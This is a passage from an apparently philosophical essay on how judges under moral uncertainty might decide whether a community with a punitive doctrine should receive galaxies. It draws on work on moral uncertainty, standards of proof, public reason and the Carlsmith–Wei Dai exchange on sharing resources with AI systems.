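| Suffering-focused costs × 10 | 37 | 304.3 | 11% | Exclude |
| Rights-based costs × 10 | 304.3 | 37 | 89% | Admit |

The evidence about K, the judges' credences, and each theory's threshold are the same in every row. To choose between the rows, the judges would need an intertheoretic comparison, a measure of how much is at stake under one theory relative to another.

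Averaging the cost ratios instead of the costs doesn't help, because the resulting threshold depends on which cost is the numerator. The three ratios of the cost of wrongful exclusion to the cost of wrongful inclusion are 0.01, 100 and 1. Their weighted average is about 30, which gives a threshold of 97%. If we invert the ratios, the weighted average is again about 30, but the threshold is 3%.

Two theories can agree on a comparison without giving us a single exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two identical people is twice as good as saving one, but if we set the value of saving one person equal on both, the exchange rate depends on which person we choose. In their example, a drug gives someone nine more years of life, and the prioritarian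 value of a life is the square root of its length. For a sixteen-year-old, the utilitarian gain is 25 − 16 = 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a sixty-four-year-old, the utilitarian gain is still 9 but the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about seventeen. These two theories are similar, so an exchange rate between a suffering-focused theory and a rights-based one will probably be even harder to find.

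MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless think some comparisons are possible. They treat a theory with all its costs multiplied by ten as a different theory, on which everything matters ten times as much. The judges would then have to divide their credence among such versions.

Under this approach, uncertainty about the unit can shift the threshold even when the judges think errors in either direction are equally likely. Suppose they think the suffering-focused costs in the table are equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. These possibilities don't cancel out, because the average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05. The threshold therefore falls to about 19%, and the judges should exclude K. If they have the same doubt about the rights-based costs instead, the threshold rises to about 81%.

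### Theories with extreme stakes

Even if the judges agreed on a unit, a theory on which the stakes are enormous could still greatly change their threshold. If they moved one percentage point of credence from the even-handed theory to a theory that puts the costs at 1 and 1,000,000, the threshold would fall from 50% to about 0.3%.

Infinite costs are an even bigger problem. A theory on which wrongful exclusion is infinitely bad would override all the finite ones, however little credence the judges gave it. If they also gave some credence to a theory on which wrongful inclusion is infinitely bad, both options would have an infinite expected cost and the calculation would give no answer.

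MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of fanaticism. They reply that it also arises under uncertainty about facts, since there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only churchgoers. They expect the same solution to work for both. That is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but judges deciding about K can't wait for the solution. They also suggest that absolute prohibitions may only rank options, without implying how much worse one is than another. The judges could then count such a theory for or against excluding K, but its stakes could not outweigh those of all the other theories.

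### Giving every theory an equal say

Several methods need no common unit. The table shows how each would treat K with the original credences and after the judges move 0.1 of their credence from the even-handed theory to the suffering-focused one.

| | Original credences | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise the theories' variance | Admit | Admit |
| Follow the likeliest theory | Admit | Exclude |
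| Take the median threshold | Admit | Admit |
| Let delegates vote, without bargaining | Admit | Admit |
| Bargain over a lottery | 30% chance of exclusion | 40% chance of exclusion |
| Divide the galaxies | K gets 70% of its request | K gets 60% of its request |

When theories cannot be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed making the gap between the best and worst options the same for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that Lockhart's method gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every act at one of two extremes. Under his method, someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value might have to tell the truth to a murderer at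 the door.

With only two options, equal variance across theories means equal gaps between the options' expected costs. At K's 30%, excluding it has an expected cost 69.7 higher than admitting it on the rights-based theory and 4 higher on the even-handed theory. On the suffering-focused theory, admitting it has an expected cost 29.3 higher. Rescaling makes the three gaps equal, so the 0.7 credence in favour of admitting K outweighs the 0.3 against, and the threshold is 50%.

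But an option that nobody would choose can change this verdict. Suppose the judges could also attack K, at an expected cost of 5 on the suffering-focused theory, 10,000 on the rights-based theory and 1,000 on the even-handed one. Attacking K is worse than excluding it on all three theories. But the last two figures are so large that rescaling shrinks the gap between admitting and excluding K almost to zero on those theories. The larger gap on the suffering-focused theory then determines the result, and the judges exclude K.

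Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate the same problem with a hopeless application to a grant programme. They suggest measuring the variance only among options that no other option beats on every theory. That would exclude the attack from the calculation, and K would be admitted again. A serious third option could still change how the other two rank against each other, which MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept.

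### Following one theory or the middle one

In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the simpler rule of following the theory in which we have the most credence. For K's judges this is the even-handed theory, so the threshold is 50%. If several theories tie for first place, the judges must not follow the one they have violated most recently.

The main objection is that the answer depends on how we count theories. Suppose the even-handed theory has two versions, with cost ratios of 1 to 1 and 1.1 to 1, and the judges have a credence of 0.2 in each. The suffering-focused and rights-based theories then tie for first place. The judges may start with either, but must then keep following it, because they will have violated the other one more recently. Every later claimant would face a threshold of 1% or 99%, depending on which theory the judges happened to follow first.

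Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as one only if we are certain we will never face a case where they disagree. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, almost any real person would then have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. Someone might have to follow a theory with 2% credence even though 98 similar theories, with 1% each, all forbade what it recommended.

The judges can avoid this by taking the median of the theories' thresholds, weighted by credence. In the example the thresholds are 1%, 50% and 99%, and the median is 50%. A theory favours exclusion when K's probability is above its threshold, so the median gives the same verdict as choosing the option more likely to be right. Splitting the even-handed theory in two would barely move the median.

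Extreme stakes can't dominate the median, but only because it ignores stakes except as they affect each theory's threshold. If wrongful inclusion were a million times as bad as wrongful exclusion under the suffering-focused theory, instead of a hundred times, the median would stay at 50%. The median can also change abruptly, dropping from 50% to 1% once the judges' credence in the suffering-focused theory passes one half.

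### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, though he offered this only as a kind of metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose rules for such a parliament. The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will choose the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates think even a small minority could win, they all have a reason to look for a compromise.

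If the delegates can only admit or exclude K, 70 out of 100 vote to admit it. Bargaining becomes useful when they have a middle option, such as admitting K under permanent inspection.

| | Exclude | Admit | Lottery (30% exclude, 70% admit) | Admit under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, suffering-focused | 0.7 | 30 | 21.2 | 5 |
| Expected cost, rights-based | 70 | 0.3 | 21.2 | 5 |
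| Expected cost, even-handed | 7 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

With these illustrative costs for inspection, every delegate would prefer it to the lottery, although no theory ranks it first. Judges who chose the option most likely to be right would never choose inspection.

Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament's choices can form a cycle. If a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The parliament also needs detailed rules, and they admit that choosing the right ones may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

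Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a more exact method, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargaining fails. For each theory, we take an agreement's gain over the disagreement point and raise it to the power of our credence in the theory. We then multiply the results and choose the agreement with the highest product. Multiplying one theory's unit by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change which agreement we choose.

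The agreement can be a lottery. Let *q* be the chance that the judges exclude K, and let the disagreement point be the worst available result on each theory. The gain is then proportional to *q* on the suffering-focused theory and to 1 − *q* on the other two, so the judges should maximise:

*q*^0.3 × (1 − *q*)^0.3 × (1 − *q*)^0.4 = *q*^0.3 × (1 − *q*)^0.7

This is highest when *q* is 0.3. The judges should therefore exclude K with 30% probability. That figure comes from their credence in the suffering-focused theory, not from K's own 30%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the corresponding result for two theories and two options.

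The main difficulty is choosing the disagreement point, since moral theories don't really bargain and nothing would happen if they failed to agree. If K stays out by default, every alternative is worse on the suffering-focused theory, so K stays out even if the judges give that theory only 1% credence. If K comes in by default, every alternative is worse on the rights-based theory, so K comes in. The disagreement point would then work like a presumption, and the judges' credences would hardly matter.

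The result also depends on whether we take decisions one at a time. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny is evenly split between two moral theories and has two choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to local homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. One theory gives far more weight to the choice about killing, and the other to the choice about money. If Jenny considers the choices separately, bargaining recommends tossing a coin for each. If she considers them together, it tends to recommend following each theory on the choice to which that theory gives more weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

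### Dividing the galaxies

Galaxies are easier to divide than most things people disagree about. Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts from the idea of dividing our resources among the theories we find plausible and using each share as that theory recommends. In Lloyd's example, someone with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities would give them 60% of her donations. If the judges divided K's 200 million galaxies this way, they would withhold 60 million on behalf of the suffering-focused theory and give K the other 140 million.

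This is a poor result on the suffering-focused theory, because an abhorrent K could still do 70% of the harm. Simple division also can't settle an all-or-nothing choice, which this would be if K could do equally terrible things with any share at all.

Dividing resources can produce the worst outcome according to every theory. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine ten giraffes trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Someone unsure how much canaries matter could use half the bricks on each shaft, but the water would then wash debris into both and kill all the animals. Giving K part of its request might be a similar mistake, since K would have both a grievance and the means to act on it.

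Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine a marketplace in which a representative of each theory owns a share of the resources and can trade. If the representatives reach no deal, the resources are divided proportionally. This is the disagreement point, and Nash's formula selects an agreement that improves on it. The suffering-focused representative might release its 60 million galaxies if K accepted inspection of all 200 million.

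This settles what happens when bargaining fails, but it assumes that the galaxies are the judges' to divide. On a rights-based theory, K may have as good a claim to them as anyone else, and the judges would then be bargaining with something they do not own.

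## Can the threshold be set without presupposing the verdict?

Every method of combining moral theories starts from the judges' own confidence in each theory. Community K would not share that confidence, since, given its doctrine of punishment, it presumably gives little credence to any theory on which its use of the galaxies would be a catastrophe. If the judges set the threshold by their own values, K can complain that they condemned it before looking at the evidence. How serious this complaint is depends partly on what it would mean for the judges to be wrong.

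### What would a mistaken verdict be?

An error, as provisionally defined, is a verdict that full information and sound moral judgement would reverse. Moral realists, who hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, can accept this definition as it stands. On their view, if creating minds in order to punish them is intolerable, K is wrong about that, and a panel that admitted K because its members shared the mistake would have made an error even if nobody ever noticed.

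Other philosophers tie the standard to the person who judges. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when imagining it as fully as possible. On a view like this, the judges err if they would reverse their verdict after vividly imagining both life in K's prisons and life in a community that others had shut out. But K's members might imagine all of that and still want to punish. Excluding K would then be correct by the judges' standard and wrongful by K's, and there would be no further standard for choosing between them.

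Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, just as every accusation of witchcraft is false. If they are right, the judges could still make mistakes by their own standards, such as misreading K's plans, and could still use the threshold formula, which only requires preferences among the four outcomes. But K could put its own preferences into the same formula, and neither side could correctly accuse the other of a moral error.

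Non-cognitivists, who think that moral statements express attitudes such as disapproval, can still call a verdict mistaken if they use a minimal sense of truth. In this sense, which Estlund (1998) uses in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, "murder is wrong" is true if and only if murder is wrong, so anyone who accepts that murder is wrong can call the statement true without believing in moral facts. Degrees of confidence are harder for non-cognitivists to explain, and MacAskill and colleagues consider moral uncertainty a significant problem for them. The judges need to say both how bad K's punishments would be and how sure they are of that, and it is not obvious how the strength of one attitude could express both.

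### Should moral doubt change the verdict?

Some philosophers accept that we can be wrong about morality but deny that we should hedge against it. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two people. Carla is baking a cake and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains syrup but may contain arsenic. Martha thinks eating steak is probably permissible but isn't sure. Weatherson thinks Carla would do wrong to use the bottle even if it turned out to hold syrup, but that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak if eating meat is in fact permissible. If she refused it as a precaution, she would be acting out of concern for morality in the abstract, since she doesn't value the cow's interests. Michael Smith had called such a motive a fetish.

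Weatherson also attacks the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. If Martha were sure of this principle, the slightest doubt about eating meat would force her to conclude that ordering the steak was certainly wrong. The principle also applies only to people who have a safe option, as Martha does if she can order tofu. Weatherson notes that a legislator who bans meat has none, because the ban may wrongly restrict people's liberty. Like the legislator, K's judges have no safe option.

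In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) describes Bob, who promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob has been listening to speeches that call it a grave wrong to teach a woman to drive, and he is now 10% sure they are right. If the wrong would be grave enough, hedging requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her anyway and that she could fairly resent him if he refused. More generally, if people ought to follow their moral credences, then someone certain of a false moral view ought to act on it and cannot be blamed for doing so. Harman denies that a false moral view excuses anyone, but admits that this premise is controversial.

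Harman still thinks doubts about ordinary facts should count. A police officer who is 10% sure that a cleaner is behind the targets should not practise her shooting. So the judges may consider their uncertainty about what K would do, but not about whether it would be intolerable. If they think there is a 30% chance that K would lead to such punishment, and are 90% sure that the punishment would be intolerable, they may not multiply the two to get 27%. The correct figure is 30% if the punishment is intolerable and zero if it isn't.

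*Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* replies to Weatherson that Martha could be moved by the cow's interests themselves, even if she only suspects that they matter, just as people drive to shops that they aren't sure are open. According to the paper, someone who knows that they are unsure about morality and ignores that uncertainty is taking a "leap of faith", which is hardly a better motive. MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which nothing counts against caution. Jane would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally, and she thinks animal welfare might matter, so it would be strange for her to choose the foie gras.

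They also mention studies in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Judges who felt sure of their moral views would therefore have some reason to doubt that certainty. Harman may be right about blame, but advising the judges to act on the correct morality helps little when they don't know which one it is. Hedging doesn't answer K's complaint either, because the judges would hedge only between theories that *they* find plausible.

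### How surely must a norm be proved?

Courts already apply standards of proof to questions that no further facts would settle. In 1827, for example, Justice Bushrod Washington borrowed the language of criminal trials when he wrote that the Supreme Court should presume a law valid until someone proved beyond all reasonable doubt that it violated the constitution. The American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer argued in 1893 that a court should strike down a statute only if the legislature had made a mistake about the constitution so clear that it was not open to rational question. He reasoned that a constitution often allows several reasonable readings, and that the choice among them belongs to the legislature.

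Gary Lawson, another legal scholar, observed in 1992 that lawyers have elaborate rules about how strongly a fact must be proved but hardly any for legal claims. A court choosing among readings of a statute could adopt the best one available or insist on one that is more likely right than wrong. If three readings have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first is the best available but is probably wrong.

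The judges could face the same choice. They might find that a claimant is intolerable under the best-supported account of the intolerable, yet think that account is probably wrong. This is improbable in K's case, but it could easily happen with a community whose way of life is merely repellent. Under a rule like Thayer's, the judges would exclude a claimant only if it were intolerable on every reasonable moral view. But they would then have to decide which moral views are reasonable. A court and a legislature at least accept the same constitution, whereas K and its judges have no common text to interpret.

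### The values on trial

People judge how serious a mistake would be by their own moral standards, as the philosopher Richard Rudner noted in 1953. Kaivanto and Steel, who build on his argument, leave open whose values should determine the error costs. In a trial for theft this is rarely a problem, because the legal seriousness of theft doesn't depend on the thief's opinion of it. In K's case, the judges must assign a value to K's future and to the suffering of its victims, and K's view of those two things is what they are judging.

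People can weigh errors very differently even when their disagreements are much less exotic. Jellema describes a 2011 survey in which Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked former mental patients and psychiatrists about restraining patients in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain somebody who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. If we count only the errors, the former patients' ratio gives a threshold for restraint of 141/142, or about 99%, and the psychiatrists' gives 1/8, or 12.5%. The two groups would therefore reach opposite verdicts on a patient who was 50% likely to need restraint.

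The former patients' views should count even though they have a stake in the matter. They may know better than the doctors what restraint is like, and the doctors have a stake too, since they work among the people they fail to restrain. But a committee that averaged its members' thresholds would settle on about 56% with equal numbers of each group and about 34% with three doctors for every former patient, so whoever appoints the committee has a large influence on the threshold. Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus on these costs for a survey to find. Members of a single profession can disagree almost as much. In another study Jellema cites, judges put the standard for short-term psychiatric commitment anywhere between 1% and 56%.

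K's case is harder because the claimant might itself sit on the committee. Suppose communities A and B set thresholds of 10% and 30%, while K sets one of 95%. Everyone accepts the 30% estimate of K's probability, and each panel averages its members' thresholds.

| Panel | Average threshold | Community K, at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | Exclude |
| A, B and K | 45% | Admit |

Each panel's verdict seems to justify its own membership, since the panel without K finds K too dangerous to include and the panel with K finds it fit to include. K didn't need an extreme threshold to change the result, because any threshold above 50% would have raised the panel's average above 30%. Using the median would stop K from gaining anything by exaggerating, but the three-member panel's threshold would then be exactly 30%, and admitting K would be just as good as excluding it.

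A and B could let K speak but not vote, as courts do with the accused, on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. This rule appears neutral, since it doesn't assume that K is abhorrent, but it still lowers the threshold from 45% to 20% and so excludes K. A and B also have an interest in the verdict, because they may be able to take K's galaxies if K loses them. Disqualifying every interested party might leave nobody to judge. No version of the panel includes the minds that K might create.

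### Who is qualified to judge?

On whose objections should count, political liberals hold that political power is legitimate only if it rests on principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, despite their different religions and philosophies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this idea between consent and truth. People need not already agree to the principles, but a principle's being true is not enough to make it acceptable to everyone.

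Estlund points out that this requirement applies to itself. If it gave all redheads the right of rejection, it would fail its own test, since many redheads would deny that the approval of redheads matters. It passes only if the qualified group is what Estlund calls insular, meaning that every member recognises all the members, and nobody else, as qualified.

The panel of A, B and K probably isn't insular. A would exclude K at any probability above 10%, so it is unlikely to accept K as a fellow judge. A and B form an insular panel if B agrees to leave K out, but K alone is also an insular panel if it recognises no other judge. The test favours groups whose members think alike, and many groups can pass it. Estlund's example of such a group is the Branch Davidians, a religious sect.

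Estlund concludes that the boundary of the qualified group must be correct, not just accepted by its members. A Branch Davidian can appeal to the truth as readily as anyone else, but at most one of the rival groups can be right. Siscoe and Schaefer reply that political liberals can remain non-committal about truth. If Estlund is right, K's judges need not treat the two panels as equally legitimate, but they still need the moral judgement that K disputes to decide which one is legitimate.

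The political philosopher John Rawls limited the group to reasonable people, who will propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do the same. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he declined to engage with people who see politics as a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth. In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Jonathan Quong similarly defines reasonable people as those who share an ideal of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. Neo-Nazis who march to deny other citizens' equal standing are attacking that system, so they have no protected right to march for that purpose.

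K may be reasonable towards its neighbours, respecting their borders, keeping its agreements and asking only for an equal share. But it is unreasonable if the minds it would create also count as free and equal persons, as most people would probably say they do. That is a moral judgement about K's conduct, and K could reject it. Quong's argument also concerns what people may do, so it supports banning K's prisons more clearly than it supports giving K no galaxies.

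"Reasonable" can also be defined in other ways. Billingham argues that perfectionists, who want the state to promote good ways of living, can define a different group of citizens as reasonable and equally claim to justify their rules to all of them. K could do the same by counting as reasonable only those who accept that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

If K had a right of rejection, the others might be unable to justify protecting anyone from K. Van Schoelandt (2014), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, examines the general objection that liberals who must justify coercion to everyone cannot justify using it against deeply illiberal people. Sandel raises a related problem in his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which has the same title as the book. Before the American Civil War, Senator Stephen Douglas wanted national politics to stay neutral about slavery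 for the sake of peace. Sandel asks how political liberals can reject Douglas's position without relying on a moral view about slavery.

The threshold probably can't be set without presupposing the verdict, but that is a weaker objection than it sounds. Any rule that protects K's victims must assume that they matter. K's adherents can fairly ask the judges to state that assumption openly and apply it to every claimant, but they can't expect the judges to do without any such assumption. The judges should be more cautious when they act before any harm has occurred. Quong has defended the preventive containment of unreasonable views, and Pennanen (2015), in *Political liberalism and the preventive containment of unreasonable beliefs and behavior*, argues that Quong's approach raises significant worries.

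### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls also proposed that, to choose principles fairly, people imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own place in society or even their own idea of a good life. Behind the veil, A, B and K could choose a threshold without knowing which of them it would be used against.

The result depends on who stands behind the veil. If only claimants do, and an abhorrent community would leave its neighbours alone, none of them has anything to fear from wrongful inclusion, so they would choose never to exclude anyone. The result changes if K has one billion members, would create 99 billion victims if it were abhorrent, and those victims also stand behind the veil. Even if a wrongly excluded member of K loses as much as a victim suffers, wrongful inclusion is then 99 times as bad as wrongful exclusion, and the threshold for exclusion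 is 1%. The victims would also exist only if the others admitted K, whereas people behind Rawls's veil know that they exist and are only unsure who they are.

K's members might not change their minds even if they had to imagine being punished themselves. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements must apply to everyone alike, conceded in 1963 that a fanatical enough Nazi could agree that he should die if he turned out to be Jewish. K's members might likewise sincerely say that they would deserve whatever they inflicted on others. They might choose differently if the veil hid this conviction from them, but they could then object that the people who chose were no longer them.

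### Revising the threshold

Jellema suggests starting with a tentative threshold and improving it through reflective equilibrium, a method in which we adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they agree. We list the costs and benefits of each outcome, assign values to them, calculate the threshold and ask whether it is reasonable. If it isn't, we look for what we got wrong.

In an example about a fictional institution for violent offenders, Jellema begins by assuming that leaving a dangerous person free is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. With values of −1 and −0.1 for these errors, −0.05 for a correct detention and 0 for a correct release, the threshold is about 10%. This seems far too low, because it would let the state lock people up on slight suspicion. The ten-to-one figure came from the psychologist John Monahan, who was comparing a killing with three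 days of needless confinement. The institution can hold people for up to two years, and the violence it prevents is often much less serious than murder. Jellema therefore assigns much worse values to detention, and the threshold rises to about 52%.

The judges could keep adjusting the costs until they get the threshold they wanted. K, for example, could go through the same four steps and stop at 95%. But Jellema had a reason to revise the first ratio. It came from a case with a much shorter detention and a much worse crime, and people who disagree about liberty and safety could all see that. Reflective equilibrium can remove mistakes of this kind without assuming anything about who is right.

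The test can also expose special pleading. Suppose that A's neighbours think A is 12% likely to be abhorrent. They should exclude it by A's own threshold of 10%. A must then accept its exclusion, show that the estimate is wrong or raise its threshold. K would face the same problem if it set a 95% threshold for its own exclusion but a 5% threshold for excluding heretics. The test wouldn't stop a consistent fanatic, but it requires no prior verdict on anyone's doctrine.

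If the judges still can't agree on a panel, they can look for verdicts that every panel would reach. Any average of the thresholds 10%, 30% and 95% lies between 10% and 95%, so every panel would give a share to a claimant that is 5% likely to be abhorrent and refuse one that is 97% likely to be. The choice of panel matters only for claimants in between, such as K. But this approach still requires the judges to mean the same thing by "abhorrent". If K sees nothing intolerable in punishing the minds it creates, it can accept any threshold and put its own probability of being abhorrent at zero.

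## Who should bear the burden of proof?

Panels that disagree about Community K could adopt a presumption, either admitting K unless someone shows that it is abhorrent or excluding it until it shows that it is harmless. How much difference this would make depends on what they mean by a presumption.

### What a presumption can change

A presumption can be a starting probability that the judges adopt before they look at the evidence. It can also be a tie-breaking rule for undecided cases, or a duty to produce evidence, under which one side loses if it produces none. The table shows how each would treat K if the judges thought the two errors equally bad, which would make their threshold 50%.

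| | Presume inclusion | Presume exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | Start at 5%; the evidence brings K to 30%: admit | Start at 50%; the same evidence brings K to 89%: exclude |
| Tie-breaking rule | K is at 30%: admit | K is still at 30%: admit |
| Duty to produce evidence | K has no duty, so its silence means nothing; it stays at 30%: admit | K has the duty and stays silent; it rises to 77%: exclude |

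The first row uses the earlier estimate that the evidence about K is roughly eight times as likely if K is abhorrent as if K is harmless.

The tie-breaking rule matters only when K's probability is exactly at the threshold. In the US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a boy with learning disabilities wanted his school district to pay for a private school. The judge who first heard the case thought the evidence was close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a higher court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, but said that very few cases are so evenly balanced. If the judges could say only that K's probability was near the threshold, they would need the rule more often.

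The burden of proof is only a tie-breaking rule, even when K must prove that it is harmless. If K must show that it is at least 95% likely to be harmless, the judges have set the threshold for exclusion at a 5% chance of harm.

The duty to produce evidence, by contrast, is logically independent of the threshold, as Hay and Spier (1997) show in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*. In their example, both sides in a lawsuit have access to perfectly reliable evidence of whether the defendant was negligent, and both know that the defendant will lose if nobody presents it. If the defendant doesn't present the evidence, the court should conclude that it shows negligence, whether the court's threshold is 1% or 99%.

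Silence would usually be weaker evidence than this. Suppose that, if K had the duty, a harmless K would stay silent 10% of the time and an abhorrent one 80% of the time. Silence would then be eight times as likely from an abhorrent K, so it would raise the probability that K is abhorrent from 30% to 77%. Without the duty, K would have no reason to speak whether it was harmless or abhorrent, and the judges could learn nothing from its silence.

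### Innocent, or not proved guilty

*Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* (Laudan 2013) denies that the presumption of innocence is a starting probability. Jurors can't make themselves believe that a stranger is innocent, but they can easily accept that they haven't yet seen any proof of guilt. American judges also tell jurors to presume the accused innocent until they are satisfied that the government has proved its case. If this were an instruction about probability, jurors could not become more suspicious as the evidence mounted.

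*The Presumption of Innocence* (Laudan, 2005) distinguishes material innocence from probatory innocence. People are materially innocent if they didn't commit the crime, and probatorily innocent if nobody has proved that they did. An acquittal shows only that guilt wasn't proved. *Need verdicts come in pairs?* (Laudan, 2010) points out that under a 95% standard of proof, an acquitted person could be anything from demonstrably innocent to very probably guilty.

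Courts could therefore tell the public much more than they do. Laudan compares them to a furniture clerk who measures a chair and tells the customer it will fit through the door, but refuses to give its dimensions. With a threshold of 50%, K's judges would give the same verdict on K as on a community that was only 1% likely to be abhorrent, although the neighbours might want to watch K much more closely. If K had to prove itself 95% likely to be harmless, its exclusion would be just as uninformative, because K is probably harmless but would get the same verdict as communities that were almost certainly abhorrent. The judges could avoid this by publishing their probability with the verdict.

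Jefferys, a commenter on Laudan's essay, defends the use of starting probabilities but wants to keep them separate from the costs of error, and places the reluctance to convict innocent people in the costs. This seems right for K too. If the judges have already set a high threshold because wrongful exclusion is so bad, also starting from an artificially low probability would count the same concern twice.

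Jefferys also warns against using the same evidence twice. If K's accusers became suspicious because of its doctrine, and the judges started from that suspicion and then counted the doctrine as new evidence, K's probability would rise from 30% to about 78%. Laudan thinks the presumption of innocence is useful mainly because it tells jurors to disregard the fact that the accused is on trial. K's judges could adopt that rule without believing anything false about K.

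### The case for presuming inclusion

Carlsmith draws on the liberal idea that people may use what is theirs as they like, for example to play noise music or collect stamps, unless they do certain kinds of harm. Interference is often justified because it prevents a worse intrusion, such as the abuse of a child in a private home. He argues that, unless we have a clear reason to exclude them, we should extend this tolerance to AI systems that have values unlike ours, can be wronged, and share the world with us. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude them. It strongly protects a claimant whose values are merely strange, but it protects K less, because K's neighbours can point to a doctrine that recommends torture.

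Carlsmith adds that the more differences in values we allow to justify coercion, the more we must expect either violence or uniformity. If the judges excluded value systems by default, doubt alone would justify exclusion, and more communities would fear being excluded.

K would also find it very hard to prove a negative about its own future. In the Supreme Court's *Kimm v. Rosenberg* (1960), a man facing deportation applied for relief closed to Communists. He refused to say whether he was one, citing his right against self-incrimination, and lost because he had not proved he was eligible. A dissent objected that he had to "prove a negative", but he at least knew whether he was a Communist. K would have to show that none of its members would ever create minds to punish them, while its accusers would need to find only one convincing plan to do so.

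The judges have a further reason for caution, which is that confident majorities have historically tended to be too harsh on unpopular minorities and too lenient on their own practices. In *Schneiderman v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court recalled the countless people whom the Old World had burned, imprisoned or exiled for their political and religious beliefs. Confident majorities have also tolerated atrocities such as slavery. Since K is an unpopular minority, the judges should probably worry more about being too harsh when they judge K, and about being too lenient when they judge themselves.

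### Keeping the option of doing right later

The strongest argument for presuming exclusion is that the others can always give K its galaxies later, but may never be able to take them back. The computer engineer Wei Dai made the general argument in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. Our descendants might become extraordinarily good philosophers and, after millions of years, discover which moral theory is right. By then they may control only a small part of the universe, because we gave the rest to AI systems with different values. Wei Dai would rather keep the resources until we know whether giving them away is right.

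If wrongful inclusion costs 1 and K has a 30% chance of being harmful, admitting K now has an expected cost of 0.3. If the judges would eventually learn the truth and act on it, waiting costs something only if K is harmless. When the delay costs a harmless K an amount *d*, the expected cost of waiting is 0.7*d*, which is less than 0.3 if *d* is below about 0.43. Judges with a threshold of 50% would admit K if they had to decide once and for all, but they could still have good reason to make it wait.

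But the judges in K's case are unsure only whether K would inflict its punishments, and a million years of moral philosophy might not settle that. Wei Dai's argument works better for claimants whose plans are clear but whose values are hard to assess.

Carlsmith replied that any small group could use the same argument against everyone else. His example comes from a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which programmers have an extremely powerful AI carry out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The programmers could instead have it follow only their own idealised wishes, on the grounds that if sharing power with the rest of humanity turned out to be right, they would discover this later and could share it then.

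Wei Dai gave two reasons why the cases differ. Other people would not trust the programmers to reflect well, resist corruption and eventually share power, so the programmers would provoke a lot of conflict by keeping it. The programmers also shouldn't trust themselves, because individuals and small groups who try to work out morality alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck. Humanity as a whole is arguably the only group we know can make lasting philosophical progress.

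Another commenter, Tamsin Leake, suggested that the group could defer to others after taking power. Wei Dai answered that many people who seemed idealistic have refused to give up power. The prudent course is never to acquire that much power, or to share it as soon as possible.

These answers protect humanity from the programmers, but they also limit what K's judges may do, because K has no more reason to trust its judges than the rest of humanity has to trust the programmers. If the judges withheld galaxies from every claimant they doubted, they would become a small group that holds enormous power and promises to share it later. The argument for waiting is therefore most convincing when a broad group of communities withholds a small share from a few claimants.

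A commenter called mishka also objected that the excluded party might be the better philosopher. Wei Dai replied that humans have a history of philosophical progress and that we had no comparable evidence for AI systems, though such evidence could change the verdict. If K were a human community, it could claim the same history. Wei Dai also suggested that morality may be partly subjective, in which case we should follow our own conclusions, but K could use the same argument to justify following its own.

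### Licences and citizenship

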